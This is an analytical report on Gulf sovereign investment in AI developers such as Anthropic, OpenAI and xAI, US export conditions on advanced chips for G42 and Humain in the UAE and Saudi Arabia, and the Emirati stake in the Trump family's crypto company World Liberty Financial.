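The venture is responsible for protecting Americans' data, retraining the recommendation algorithm and moderating content. One of seven directors cannot decide these matters alone, but he can read the board papers and argue before a vote. MGX could negotiate these rights because few buyers were acceptable. At Anthropic and OpenAI, it competed with investors willing to pay record prices for almost no control.

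### Influence without votes

An investor with no votes still has influence if a company fears losing that investor's future funding. The extent of this influence depends on how much it would cost the company to replace the money. Suppose a developer refuses a Gulf government's request and a fund then withdraws a planned $5 billion investment. If other investors will supply the $5 billion at a share price 2 per cent lower, the refusal costs existing shareholders roughly $100 million, a small loss for the owners of a company worth a trillion dollars. If nobody else will invest, the developer may have to cancel a data centre.

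By this measure Anthropic is in a strong position, and no single fund is essential to it. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments even before its listing brought in $81.3 billion, and it can now sell new shares to anyone. It still has reason to please large investors, since by Mowshowitz's count it has committed to spending about $800 billion on compute.

OpenAI depends more on private investors. It put off its own listing until at least 2027, citing its work on AI safety. The $10 billion that UAE funds discussed investing would have been a third of the original $30 billion target and two-thirds of the $15 billion that CNBC reported. A developer that delays a listing for safety reasons may need state investors more in the meantime. There is no public evidence that the UAE funds asked for anything beyond shares.

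Contracts can add to the influence that a small stake brings. Humain's investment in xAI came on top of plans for a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia. In an announcement carried by Zawya, Humain described itself as both a "strategic development partner" and an investor. The two companies also plan to introduce xAI's chatbot, Grok, across the kingdom. Musk would find a shareholder with a quarter of 1 per cent harder to ignore if it also hosted a large data centre and provided access to a national market.

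Other investors also have this kind of leverage. Amazon promised OpenAI $50 billion in March 2026, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI either listing its shares or achieving artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches human abilities in every area). That gives OpenAI a direct financial reason to hurry. No Gulf investor is known to have attached a comparable condition to its money.

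### One investor in three rivals

MGX owns shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, which makes the UAE the Gulf state most exposed to the AI race, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). QIA has invested in both Anthropic and xAI. Economists worry about investors holding stakes in competing companies, which they call common ownership.

One source of influence is information, because private companies often give investors figures that they keep from competitors. MGX's directors discussed revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI at a board meeting in October 2026, before either company had listed. Some of those figures may already have been public, and revenue reveals little about how a model works. In a 2025 court filing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that investors with access to confidential information would lose it if they made non-passive investments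 in rivals. A passive investment is a stake without board seats, access to non-public technical information or a say in decisions, so this rule would still allow MGX to hold such a stake in Anthropic.

The other reason is that a common owner gains little when one of its companies beats another. Suppose a fund owns 1 per cent of each of two rival developers. If one wins a contract worth $10 billion from the other, the fund gains $100 million on the winner and loses $100 million on the loser. If each cuts its prices by $10 billion to compete for the contract, the fund loses $200 million. It would therefore prefer them to compete less.

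Economists dispute whether common ownership weakens competition. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018) estimated in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* that it had raised American air fares by 3 to 7 per cent. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) re-examined the airline data and found no such effect. The investors in those studies were among the airlines' largest shareholders, whereas MGX appears to own around 1 per cent of each developer.

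Common ownership could even help AI safety. If a race leads developers to shorten their tests, it might cause an accident that damages the whole industry. An owner of several developers would lose more from such an accident than an owner of one, so it would have a financial reason to prefer a slower, safer race. However, MGX doesn't have the votes to slow the race, and Abu Dhabi also wants to use the most capable models early.

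### Amodei's memo

Anthropic used to be more selective about Gulf money. In March 2024, when FTX's stake in Anthropic was for sale, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds but did not plan to object to Mubadala. The shares carried no voting rights, so Anthropic's concern went beyond formal control. The proceeds would have gone to FTX's creditors, so Anthropic lost little by turning down the Saudis.

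On 20 July 2025 Amodei told employees in a message that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. WIRED obtained the message and published part of it the next day.

Amodei estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and argued that without some of it Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier. He admitted that the investment would probably enrich dictators and that he was not happy about this, but he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

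He then said that Anthropic had opposed large AI data centres in the Gulf because an authoritarian government that controls the hardware could use it for military power or as leverage over democracies, but that a purely financial investment with a narrow scope would not hand over that hardware.

Amodei acknowledged that such an investment could give investors some soft power, because the implicit promise of money in later rounds could make their requests harder to refuse. He also worried that the very largest sums might come only with concessions. He proposed that Anthropic find out how much it could raise without concessions, which he expected to be many billions, and hold firm if investors asked for them.

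Amodei blamed the situation on a race to the bottom, in which each company gains an advantage by going a little further than the last. Anthropic had therefore wanted the US government to stop companies from building their largest data centres in the Gulf. The government had not done so, and competitors were going ahead. This put Anthropic at a disadvantage, and Amodei wanted to make up part of it in a less objectionable way.

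Finally, he expected accusations of hypocrisy and rejected them in advance. In his view, a company is not being inconsistent if it supports a ban on a practice but reluctantly adopts the practice once the ban has failed and everyone else is doing it.

Six weeks later Anthropic announced the round that included QIA.

### How well the argument holds up

Amodei's distinction between money and compute has held up well on formal rights. Gulf investors did not get control of Anthropic, and the share structure makes it almost impossible for them to do so. The distinction is weaker as a claim about power in general, because money can buy hardware. MGX's $20 billion gain is twice what it plans to spend in a year, and it could use that money to build the kind of data centres Amodei opposed. But Abu Dhabi's funds already manage well over $1 trillion, so the emirate could have built them without MGX's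 gain.

The claim that Anthropic needed the money is hard to assess. QIA was one of more than a dozen investors in the September 2025 round, and nothing suggests the round would have failed without it. But Amodei was writing before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, and he could not have known that the company would have $131.7 billion in hand a year later. Access to Gulf money may also have raised the price other investors paid.

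The promise to resist investor pressure is the hardest part for outsiders to test, because an investor's request and the company's refusal would both normally stay private. Anthropic could publish a list of the requests it has received from state investors, or say that it has received none, but it does not appear to have done either.

Amodei's reply to the charge of hypocrisy is partly sound. A factory owner can campaign for a pollution limit and keep polluting until it passes, since cleaning up alone might only send customers elsewhere. But the reply assumes that the company's conduct doesn't affect whether the rule passes. While Anthropic refused Gulf money, it showed that a leading developer could manage without it. When it accepted the money, it stopped being that example and gained shareholders who would lose from the rule. WIRED also quoted Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*,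 in which he argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI is introduced.

Anthropic seems to have refused Saudi money for longer. No Saudi state investor appears among the reported backers of its private rounds. Now that Anthropic is listed on the Nasdaq, however, PIF can buy its Class A shares without the company's approval, as any investor can.

### What research finds about sovereign funds as shareholders

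Finance researchers have studied sovereign funds mainly through share prices. They compare a company's share price after a fund invests with the price expected from the wider market's movements, and call the difference an abnormal return.

*The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, 2015) is the best-known comparison of sovereign and private investors. It examines 1,018 investments by sovereign funds in listed companies between 1980 and 2012. Share prices rose when a fund announced an investment, but by less than when a comparable private investor did. This discount was larger when the fund took a board seat, and when a fund under strict government control bought a bigger stake. Over the three years after the investment, the companies' sales growth and return on assets declined. The paper interprets the discount as a cost of political influence.

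Other studies are more favourable. *Firm Values and Sovereign Wealth Fund Investments* (Dewenter, Han and Malatesta, 2010) examined roughly 200 purchases and found share prices rose about 1.5 per cent on average. When funds sold, prices fell by nearly as much. At about half of the companies, the paper also found later events suggesting that the fund was monitoring or influencing the business. Fernandes (2014) used data on holdings in about 8,000 companies in 58 countries and found that sovereign ownership was associated with a premium of more than 15 per cent in company value. Funds tend to choose large, profitable companies, though, so some of that premium probably existed before they invested.

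The studies agree more than they seem to, because share prices rose on announcement in both Bortolotti and colleagues' sample and Dewenter and colleagues', and the discount appears only in comparison with private investors. The finding relevant to AI developers is that problems were greater where funds had board seats or large stakes under tight political control. Gulf funds are under tight political control, but they have neither board seats nor large stakes at Anthropic and OpenAI. MGX has both a board seat and a 15 per cent stake in TikTok's American business.

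None of this research measures safety. A company's share price could rise because a new investor brings government contracts, even if those contracts make its products more dangerous. The samples also contain few companies like Anthropic, whose co-founders can outvote all other shareholders combined.

### Has a Gulf investor changed a safety decision?

There is no public evidence that a Gulf investor has made OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI release a model early, drop a test or weaken a safety rule. When MGX joined Anthropic's May 2026 funding round, it welcomed the company's "continued investment in safety and interpretability research", The National reported. An investor can say this without giving anything up, so it is weak evidence of how MGX would react if safety work delayed a profitable product.

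The clearest documented effect of Gulf money is on Anthropic's policy on accepting it. Amodei's memo shows that the prospect of investment led the company to accept a risk he considered real, before any Gulf fund had joined one of its funding rounds.

Influence over a safety decision would be much harder to see. Managers may avoid choices that might upset an investor without being asked, and a company can usually give a commercial reason for a change of plan. Emails from a lawsuit might show what managers were thinking, or a former employee might describe a meeting. Side letters, which are private agreements that give one investor extra rights, would be stronger evidence, but companies rarely publish them.

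## Data centres in the Gulf and the conditions on American chips

The government of a country that hosts an AI developer's servers can shut down the models running on them, which a shareholder with 1 per cent of the developer cannot do. G42 is building a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and other American companies, and Humain has similar plans in Saudi Arabia. Both projects need American chips, so the US government can set conditions on them even though they are in other countries.

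### What a host can do with a data centre

A host government's crudest option is to seize the data centre. It would then have working chips, but it would need engineers to run them, and spare parts and software updates from American companies that would probably stop supplying them. Newer chips would surpass the seized ones within a few years. A government waiting for its next shipment therefore has a strong reason not to seize the data centre, but it would lose that reason if the United States had already cut off supplies.

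Pressure through electricity is harder to prove, because the government could call a power cut maintenance. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so they might lose a few hours' work in a short outage, but a long one would stop the site from serving customers. The government could also delay the permit for the next building, or the visas of the engineers due to work there.

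A host government can order staff in the country to hand over customers' data, and an American operator might then have to choose which country's law to break. The host also benefits without coercion, because local engineers learn to run very large clusters of chips and local companies get part of the computing power. Hosting a data centre gives a state more leverage over a developer than a small shareholding does, since the developer can ignore a small shareholder but cannot move the data centre.

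The model itself is harder to seize. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run it. Encryption protects weights much as it protects patient records, so a government that seizes the disks without the keys gets nothing usable. The weights are again most vulnerable during use, because the chips need them decrypted. In 2025 academic researchers broke some of the hardware protections for weights in use by attaching cheap equipment to a server's memory, and a host government can get as much physical access as it wants.

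Keeping a model's weights outside the Gulf is safer, but a data centre there cannot run the model without them. A developer could serve older models from the Gulf and keep its newest at home. This trade-off already concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, because Microsoft wrote in November 2025 that it was using its chips in the UAE to provide access to both companies' models. Anthropic's chief executive had argued against large data centres in the Gulf.

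### G42's Chinese partners

American officials feared that G42 would pass US technology to China, where the company had many contacts. The Wire China found two G42 subsidiaries in China, both run by Zhang Xiaoping, G42's chief investment officer. Zhang had been chief operating officer of Yitu, a Chinese AI company that the US government sanctioned in 2019 for allegedly aiding the surveillance of Uyghurs. In 2023 G42 set up a $10 billion investment fund with an office in Shanghai, and the fund bought a $100 million stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

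G42 also made Covid vaccines with Sinopharm, a Chinese state company, and planned a Covid testing laboratory with BGI Genomics. The US government sanctioned three BGI units in March 2023. None of this proves that G42 transferred anything it should not have, and much of it was ordinary business at a time when China had vaccines to sell. G42 answered the site's questions with a general statement about partners and shared values.

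In late 2023 G42 announced that it was cutting ties with Chinese technology firms, selling its investments in China and moving to non-Chinese equipment, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*. The equipment matters because a supplier that maintains and updates a network may be able to see its traffic, including data going to and from American chips. CoinGape's *UAE’s Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies* dates G42's removal of Huawei hardware and sale of its ByteDance stake to 2024, but CoinGape is mainly a cryptocurrency site and not a strong source for this.

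An inspector can walk through the building to confirm that the Huawei equipment is gone. The effect of the share sales depends on who bought the shares. A sale to another company that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs would have removed ByteDance from G42's holdings but changed little else. Personal contacts are even harder to check, since engineers who have worked together for years can keep talking after their employers cut ties.

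Suspicion of G42 persisted after the divestment. In a February 2026 letter, House Oversight Democrats (2026) and other members of Congress cited intelligence concerns about the company's links to Huawei and to China's military and intelligence services. Their source is a July 2024 news report, so the letter is not evidence that the links continued.

### Microsoft's agreement with G42

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 and that G42 would move its data platform and other essential systems to Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft (2024) presented the deal together with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, a binding contract on security and responsible AI. Although it is called intergovernmental, the agreement is between the two companies, which drew it up in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments.

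The agreement covers cybersecurity and physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and "know your customer" checks, in which a supplier verifies who a client is before serving it. Microsoft consulted members of both parties in Congress and changed the draft in response. The companies do not appear to have published the text, so outsiders cannot tell what happens if G42 breaks it. Microsoft would presumably have to enforce it against a company in which it owns shares, in a country where it plans to spend $15.2 billion between 2023 and 2029. Within months, Republican lawmakers objected to the deal because of concerns about China.

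Under the Biden administration, Microsoft received licences that let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE. It credits this largely to its work to meet the licences' security conditions. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s. By then the US and UAE governments were discussing far larger numbers.

### From a draft deal to licence-free chips

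During President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, two people familiar with the talks described a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027, and perhaps 2030. G42 would get a fifth and American companies the rest, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025). G42's share alone would have given the UAE three or four times the computing power it could get under the Biden administration's rules. Over the whole deal, that share could equal 1 to 1.5 million H100s, an earlier Nvidia chip, according to Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025).

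The official announcement, the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), describes the campus and promises strong security guarantees but gives no number of chips. It also reserves the campus's computing for large American cloud companies and "approved cloud service providers". This is consistent with G42 receiving a fifth of the chips only if G42 is an approved provider or its chips go outside the campus. According to Reuters, a working group was to settle the security requirements later.

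G42 waited six months for a licence of its own. On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each, according to Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026). G42's allowance was about a third of its share for one year under the draft deal. The UAE's ambassador in Washington said the first chips had reached the country by May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026).

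| Date | Recipient | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Microsoft in the UAE | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s | Export licences |
| May 2025 | The UAE, a fifth of it for G42 | 500,000 advanced chips a year | Reported draft agreement |
| Sep 2025 | Microsoft in the UAE | Equivalent of 60,400 more A100s | Export licences |
| Nov 2025 | G42 and Humain | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each | Export authorisations |
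| Jul 2026 | G42, Core42, Emirati agencies and eight US companies | No published limit | Licence-free status |

The GB300 is a much more powerful chip than the A100, so the amounts in the table are not directly comparable.

The largest change came on 10 July 2026, when *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) moved the UAE into the group of countries that get the most generous exemptions from US export licensing. According to Reuters' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips*, the UAE is the only member of the group outside the multilateral export control regimes, in which supplier countries coordinate their controls.

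Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, can now receive advanced AI chips without a licence. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries can too. Anthropic is not on the list. G42 and Core42 have the same right, but theirs is up for renewal on 6 April 2027. State-owned corporations do not share the agencies' exemption, so the arms maker EDGE would need its own approval. MGX still needs licences, but the department intends to review its applications favourably.

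The licence exemptions for the UAE cover only recipients that the United States has approved by name, according to National Law Review, which corrected some press coverage implying that the UAE could now buy anything freely. Shipments to anyone else still need a licence, and a company that resells to an unapproved user loses the exemption for that sale.

The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide on a new applicant, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. Under the ordinary licensing procedure, according to the House Democrats' letter, the Commerce Department also shares applications with the Departments of Defense and Energy, but the new rule gives neither a role. The Commerce Department expects the rule to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year, and a single application can cover thousands of chips.

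The department's stated reasons were the UAE's military partnership with the United States, its help in the war against Iran and its commitment to preventing diversion, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). Emirati officials had lobbied for chips since the Biden administration and lobbied the White House again after the war began, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. Democrats suspect that an Emirati investment in the Trump family's crypto company also played a part. The White House denies any conflict of interest, and *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) notes that the rule itself contains no evidence that the investment influenced it.

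### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The UAE-US AI Campus has a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, and Stargate UAE is its first gigawatt. G42 is building Stargate UAE for OpenAI, with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and Japan's SoftBank as partners, according to G42 (2025). G42's data-centre company, Khazna, is developing the site, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate Stargate UAE. It does not appear to be public who will own the chips. Ownership would matter in a dispute because, if G42 owned the chips, a government could keep them running without seizing foreign property.

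OpenAI is the main tenant. In October 2025 G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and several chip companies about joining the wider campus, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). The Emirati state will be a large customer too. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said Stargate UAE could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models.

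Accounts of Stargate UAE's cost differ. The UAE's AI minister put it at more than $30 billion in January 2026, up from about $20 billion the previous spring. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) applies that figure to all 5 gigawatts, while Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* gives $30 billion for the first gigawatt alone. The Reuters figure is more plausible, because chips make up most of the cost of an AI data centre and $30 billion would not buy enough of them for 5 gigawatts.

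At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including networking and cooling, G42's 35,000 GB300s would draw about 70 megawatts, and the 500,000 chips a year in the draft deal would need another gigawatt every year. The campus is well behind that pace. In October 2026 the first 200 megawatts, 4 per cent of the plan, were almost finished, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*. No start of operations had been announced by then, so the American computing power in use in the UAE was in older, smaller sites such as Microsoft's.

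### Humain's sites

Humain began building in Riyadh and Dammam in 2025. It owns its projects more directly than G42 does, with no chain of property companies in between. xAI is to be the first customer of Humain's planned 500-megawatt data centre. Humain has spoken of deploying about 600,000 Nvidia chips, and AMD, a rival chipmaker, has promised chips that could need up to a gigawatt of power by 2030. These are planned figures from Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE’s G42*, a machine-written news summary.

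The 35,000 chips approved in November 2025 are about 6 per cent of 600,000. Saudi Arabia did not get the UAE's new status in July 2026, so Humain still needs US approval for the rest. The US government therefore now has more control over Humain than over G42.

### The conditions, one by one

The US Commerce Department has published very little about the terms of the November 2025 approvals. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* mentions "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and says the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was "engaging with the companies" about them, which suggests that some details were still open on the day of the announcement. Hawkins reports in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* that the people who spoke to Bloomberg about the approvals would not describe the security conditions either.

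The closest public text to G42's and Humain's terms is a set of guidelines for "validated end users", foreign data centres that BIS approves in advance so that exporters do not need a licence for each shipment. According to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, the guidelines were still in the regulations in August 2026. The two companies' terms may be stricter or looser, but they probably address similar subjects.

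The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* calls for a credible plan to meet physical, cyber and personnel security standards, or a record of having met them. In practice this means guards and locked cages, protection against hackers, and background checks on staff. Background checks are the hardest part in Abu Dhabi, because an American company vetting an Emirati engineer may depend on records held by the government it is guarding against. The guidelines also call for a plan to respect human rights, or a record of doing so, which is unusual in a document about data centres.

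**Customer screening.** A validated data centre may have to block people who work for certain countries or for companies on the US Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American goods. It may also have to refuse such customers computing power above a set threshold, as Export Compliance Daily (2024) explained. Finding the owner behind a new company in a free zone is harder than checking a name against a list, particularly where ownership records are confidential, as they are in Abu Dhabi's financial zone.

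The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says a validated data centre must keep records and allow on-site reviews by US officials. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE, and the Commerce Department promised to monitor G42 and Humain continuously. The department has not published how often officials visit or what the companies report. A useful report would list the largest customers and each chip's serial number and location, and the data centre's operator would send it directly to the department.

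**Matching investment.** The UAE promised to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own, according to a White House statement quoted in The Algemeiner's *Trump Announces $200 Billion in Deals During UAE Visit, AI Agreement Signed*. The promise is part of the agreement between the two governments, which is separate from the licences. The UAE reaffirmed it in July 2026, but neither government appears to have published a running total. The wording is loose enough that if MGX supplied a tenth of the money for a 1-gigawatt site in Texas, the UAE might be able to count the whole gigawatt rather than a tenth of it. Either way, the promise helps keep computing power in the United States but does nothing to secure the chips in Abu Dhabi.

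The July 2026 rule weakened the legal basis for the first three conditions, because the government can attach conditions to a licence and G42 and Core42 no longer need one. Chips that arrived under the earlier approval presumably stay under its terms. For new chips, the rule's entry for the two companies lists no duties on security, screening or reporting. US controls on prohibited uses and users still apply, as does the contract with Microsoft. BIS can also withdraw the approval, and the April 2027 deadline gives G42 a good reason to behave well until then. The Commerce Department may have obtained further promises in private.

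The rule is also looser than officials had promised. In May 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the United States would authorise advanced data centres in the UAE only if they worked with American-approved operators and cloud providers, as The National (2025) reported. Emirati agencies can now buy the chips directly, and the rule does not require them to use an American operator.

### How anyone would notice diversion or remote use

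Diversion means moving chips to a buyer whom Washington has not approved. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued in May 2025 that this was easy to prevent because AI hardware is "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase". He is largely right about equipment already installed. In current systems, 72 GB300 chips fill a liquid-cooled rack that weighs more than a tonne, so G42's 35,000 chips would fill nearly 490 racks. An inspector could compare serial numbers with the exporter's shipping list and also check the electricity meter, since missing chips use no power.

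The argument is weaker for chips in transit. A dealer can split a shipment, relabel it and send part of it elsewhere before any inspector counts it. Large orders that go straight from the manufacturer to a known campus are less likely to be diverted than small ones that pass through traders. The UAE is one of the world's main trading hubs, and the July rule cites the risk that illicit networks will exploit the country's ports and new status.

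A Chinese developer could use American chips in the Gulf remotely, without moving them. Suppose it sets up a company in Singapore, which rents 5,000 chips in Abu Dhabi for two months to train a model. The rack count and the electricity bill would both look normal. The operator might notice that a new company with no products was paying for a very large job, or that its engineers logged in from China, although they could disguise their location. US export law has generally treated renting out computing power differently from shipping a chip, so preventing this kind of use depends mainly on screening customers.

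Detection therefore depends on who holds the logs and whether they have a reason to check them. The operator of an American-run site can see the size and length of each job and is directly subject to US law. At a site run by G42, the company would have to report its own customer. Smaller jobs are much harder to detect. For example, a military laboratory that used a trained model for a few hours a day would look like any other customer.

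### What the war with Iran showed

For years the Gulf states had promoted themselves as safe locations for expensive assets. After the US-Israeli strikes on Iran began in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at neighbours that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, according to Reuters, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

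In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed it on a map. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had already attacked. Being near the base puts the campus close to air defences, but also gives an enemy another reason to attack the area.

An executive at a state AI company told El Colombiano that work on Stargate UAE never stopped. But six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plan for the rest of the campus, and four of them expected a network of sites across the country instead. Officials were considering interceptors, electronic jamming and underground buildings, and they might put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously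 reviews the project's details. OpenAI also reported good progress.

Spreading out the sites would limit what a single missile could destroy. It would suit a service that answers customers' questions, which can go to any site with free chips, but it is worse for training a large model, which works best when the chips are close together. Inspection would also be harder. An American official can walk around one campus in a day or two but would need longer for a dozen sites, and the Emirati military may object to foreign inspectors entering a mountain vault.

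The attacks have also given the UAE more reason not to seize an American company's chips. It fought on the American side, carrying out dozens of airstrikes, and needs American help to protect its data centres. The wider relationship includes US security commitments and military bases, as EnterpriseAM points out. Confiscating the chips would therefore be reckless. The UAE can still make smaller demands, which may be harder to refuse when the US government is grateful to it.

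### The argument over building in the Gulf

Supporters of chip exports to the Gulf think that the Gulf states will build large data centres anyway, and that American chips bring American software, suppliers and conditions. The Middle East Institute calls the policy "compute diplomacy". Amos Hochstein, an energy and infrastructure envoy under President Biden, told a Semafor conference that the United States has never managed to restrict technology and should court countries that could otherwise move closer to China. He compared the UAE favourably with Spain, which he said had put Huawei equipment in its intelligence systems.

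G42 is the best example for supporters of chip exports. It gave up Chinese equipment and investments to get American chips, and might not have done so if Washington had flatly refused to sell them. In January 2026 the UAE also signed the Pax Silica Declaration, an American initiative on technology supply chains, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. The ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, said in May that his country was "all in on American tech" and was not hedging. The argument assumes that China could supply a comparable number of good chips. If it could not, Washington gave up more than it needed to, since G42 would have had no other supplier.

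Critics of the deals have different concerns. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, warned in 2025 that the deals could undermine building the future of AI in America. His concern is where the data centres are built, and the matching investments would partly address it if the UAE makes them. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that helping in a war does not show that a country can keep a data centre secure. Better security and inspections could meet that objection if outsiders could see the results.

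The objection that the host is authoritarian is harder to address with a security agreement, because it concerns what the host may lawfully do. Reuters reported in 2025 that the Gulf would become the third centre of AI computing power, after the United States and China, if all the proposed deals went ahead. Gulf governments would then decide who could build there and what the state could use. An inspector who found every chip in place and no Chinese customers in the logs would report full compliance, even if an Emirati agency were using the chips to search for dissidents. The guidelines for validated data centres at least mention human rights, but the July 2026 rule sets no human rights test for Emirati agencies that buy the chips themselves.

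## The Emirati investment in the Trump family's crypto company

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, an Emirati official who chairs MGX and the AI company G42, needed the US government's permission to buy advanced chips. In January 2025, four days before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, a company that Tahnoon backed agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company founded by the Trump and Witkoff families. Trump's administration would decide whether G42 could buy the chips.

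### Conflict of interest and bribery

A conflict of interest arises when someone who decides on behalf of others has a private stake that could affect the decision. Suppose a headteacher is choosing a builder for a new classroom, and one of the bidders has just bought half of her husband's shop. She has a conflict of interest even if she chooses the best builder, because the parents have to take her word for her reasons. To prove bribery, a prosecutor would have to show that she took something of value in return for the contract.

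Motives are hard to prove, so ethics rules usually apply before an official makes a decision. The official discloses the interest, then sells it, steps aside or gets a waiver. David Sacks, the White House adviser who negotiated much of the UAE chip deal, went through this procedure, according to a September 2025 investigation reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Staff of The New York Times*. The White House counsel gave him a waiver because AI shares made up less than 2 per cent of his holdings. Early investors in his venture capital firm included ADIA, which Tahnoon now chairs, and Saudi Arabia's PIF. The waiver can be criticised, but a lawyer examined Sacks's interests and put the reasons in writing.

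American conflict-of-interest law does not cover the president, as Trump has pointed out. The White House says that he has no conflict because his children manage his assets in a trust. He still has a conflict of interest by the ordinary definition, whether or not it had any effect, because the trust benefits him and he knows that he co-owns World Liberty. He confirmed his co-ownership on the television programme 60 Minutes in November 2026.

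### The deals and the decisions in order

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Sep 2024 | Trump, his sons and the Witkoffs launch World Liberty |
| Dec 2024 | Steve Witkoff, Trump's choice as Middle East envoy, visits the UAE; about a week later, two entities called Aryam Investment 1 appear in Delaware and Abu Dhabi |
| 16 Jan 2025 | Eric Trump signs the sale of 49% of World Liberty to Aryam |
| Mar 2025 | Tahnoon dines at the White House; World Liberty announces a stablecoin, USD1 |
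| Early May 2025 | World Liberty announces that MGX will use USD1 to pay for a $2bn stake in Binance, a crypto exchange |
| 13–14 May 2025 | The US drops Biden-era chip limits and reaches a preliminary deal on 500,000 chips a year for the UAE |
| 15 Jul 2025 | Deadline for Aryam's second $250m |
| 19 Nov 2025 | The Commerce Department authorises chips for G42 and Humain |
| 31 Jan 2026 | The Wall Street Journal reveals Aryam's stake |
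| 10 Jul 2026 | G42 and Emirati agencies gain licence-free access to chips |
| 14 Aug 2026 | A US regulator gives preliminary approval to a World Liberty bank |

The two men who signed for Aryam hold senior posts at G42, as Weiss reported in *How a 'spy sheikh' bought 49% of the Trump family's flagship crypto* (2026). The deal gave two of World Liberty's five board seats to Peng Xiao and Martin Edelman, G42 executives who also sit on MGX's board. Eric Trump and Zach Witkoff, the son of Steve Witkoff, held two of the other seats. Another G42 executive, Fiacc Larkin, became World Liberty's chief strategic adviser in January 2025 while keeping his job at G42.

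Aryam was to pay in two halves. Of the first $250 million, $187 million went to Trump family entities, $31 million to entities linked to the Witkoffs and $31 million to one linked to two other founders, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Confirms He Co-Owns Crypto Firm but Says 'I Know Nothing'*, which summarises the Journal's report. In total, $249 million of the first payment went to the founders, leaving very little to build the business. World Liberty has defended the deal as a private company raising capital.

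The price valued World Liberty at just over $1 billion. Its only revenue at the time came from selling a crypto token called WLFI, and Aryam had no right to the proceeds of future token sales. Aryam was therefore betting on products that did not yet exist. The terms were unusually generous to the sellers, although investors in young technology companies often take this kind of risk, and a company with the president-elect's name on it might well have seemed a good bet.

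In August 2026 the Journal reported that Tahnoon and co-investors also held 49 per cent of WLTC Holdings, the parent of World Liberty's planned trust bank, according to The Block's *Trump says he knows 'nothing' about UAE-linked investment in his crypto firm* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump-linked World Liberty crypto venture gets preliminary approval from currency comptroller* reported that the bank would issue USD1 and hold customers' crypto assets. Three indirect investors in the parent signed promises to stay passive, and Eric Trump signed one of them, Ledger Insights reported. The bank still needs final approval from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, part of the Treasury, so Trump's administration must make another decision about a business he shares with Tahnoon.

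### MGX's payment to Binance

A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, which for USD1 is one dollar. MGX bought $2 billion of USD1 from World Liberty and gave the coins to Binance in return for shares, rather than paying Binance in dollars. World Liberty could invest the dollars behind the coins and keep the interest until Binance redeemed them.

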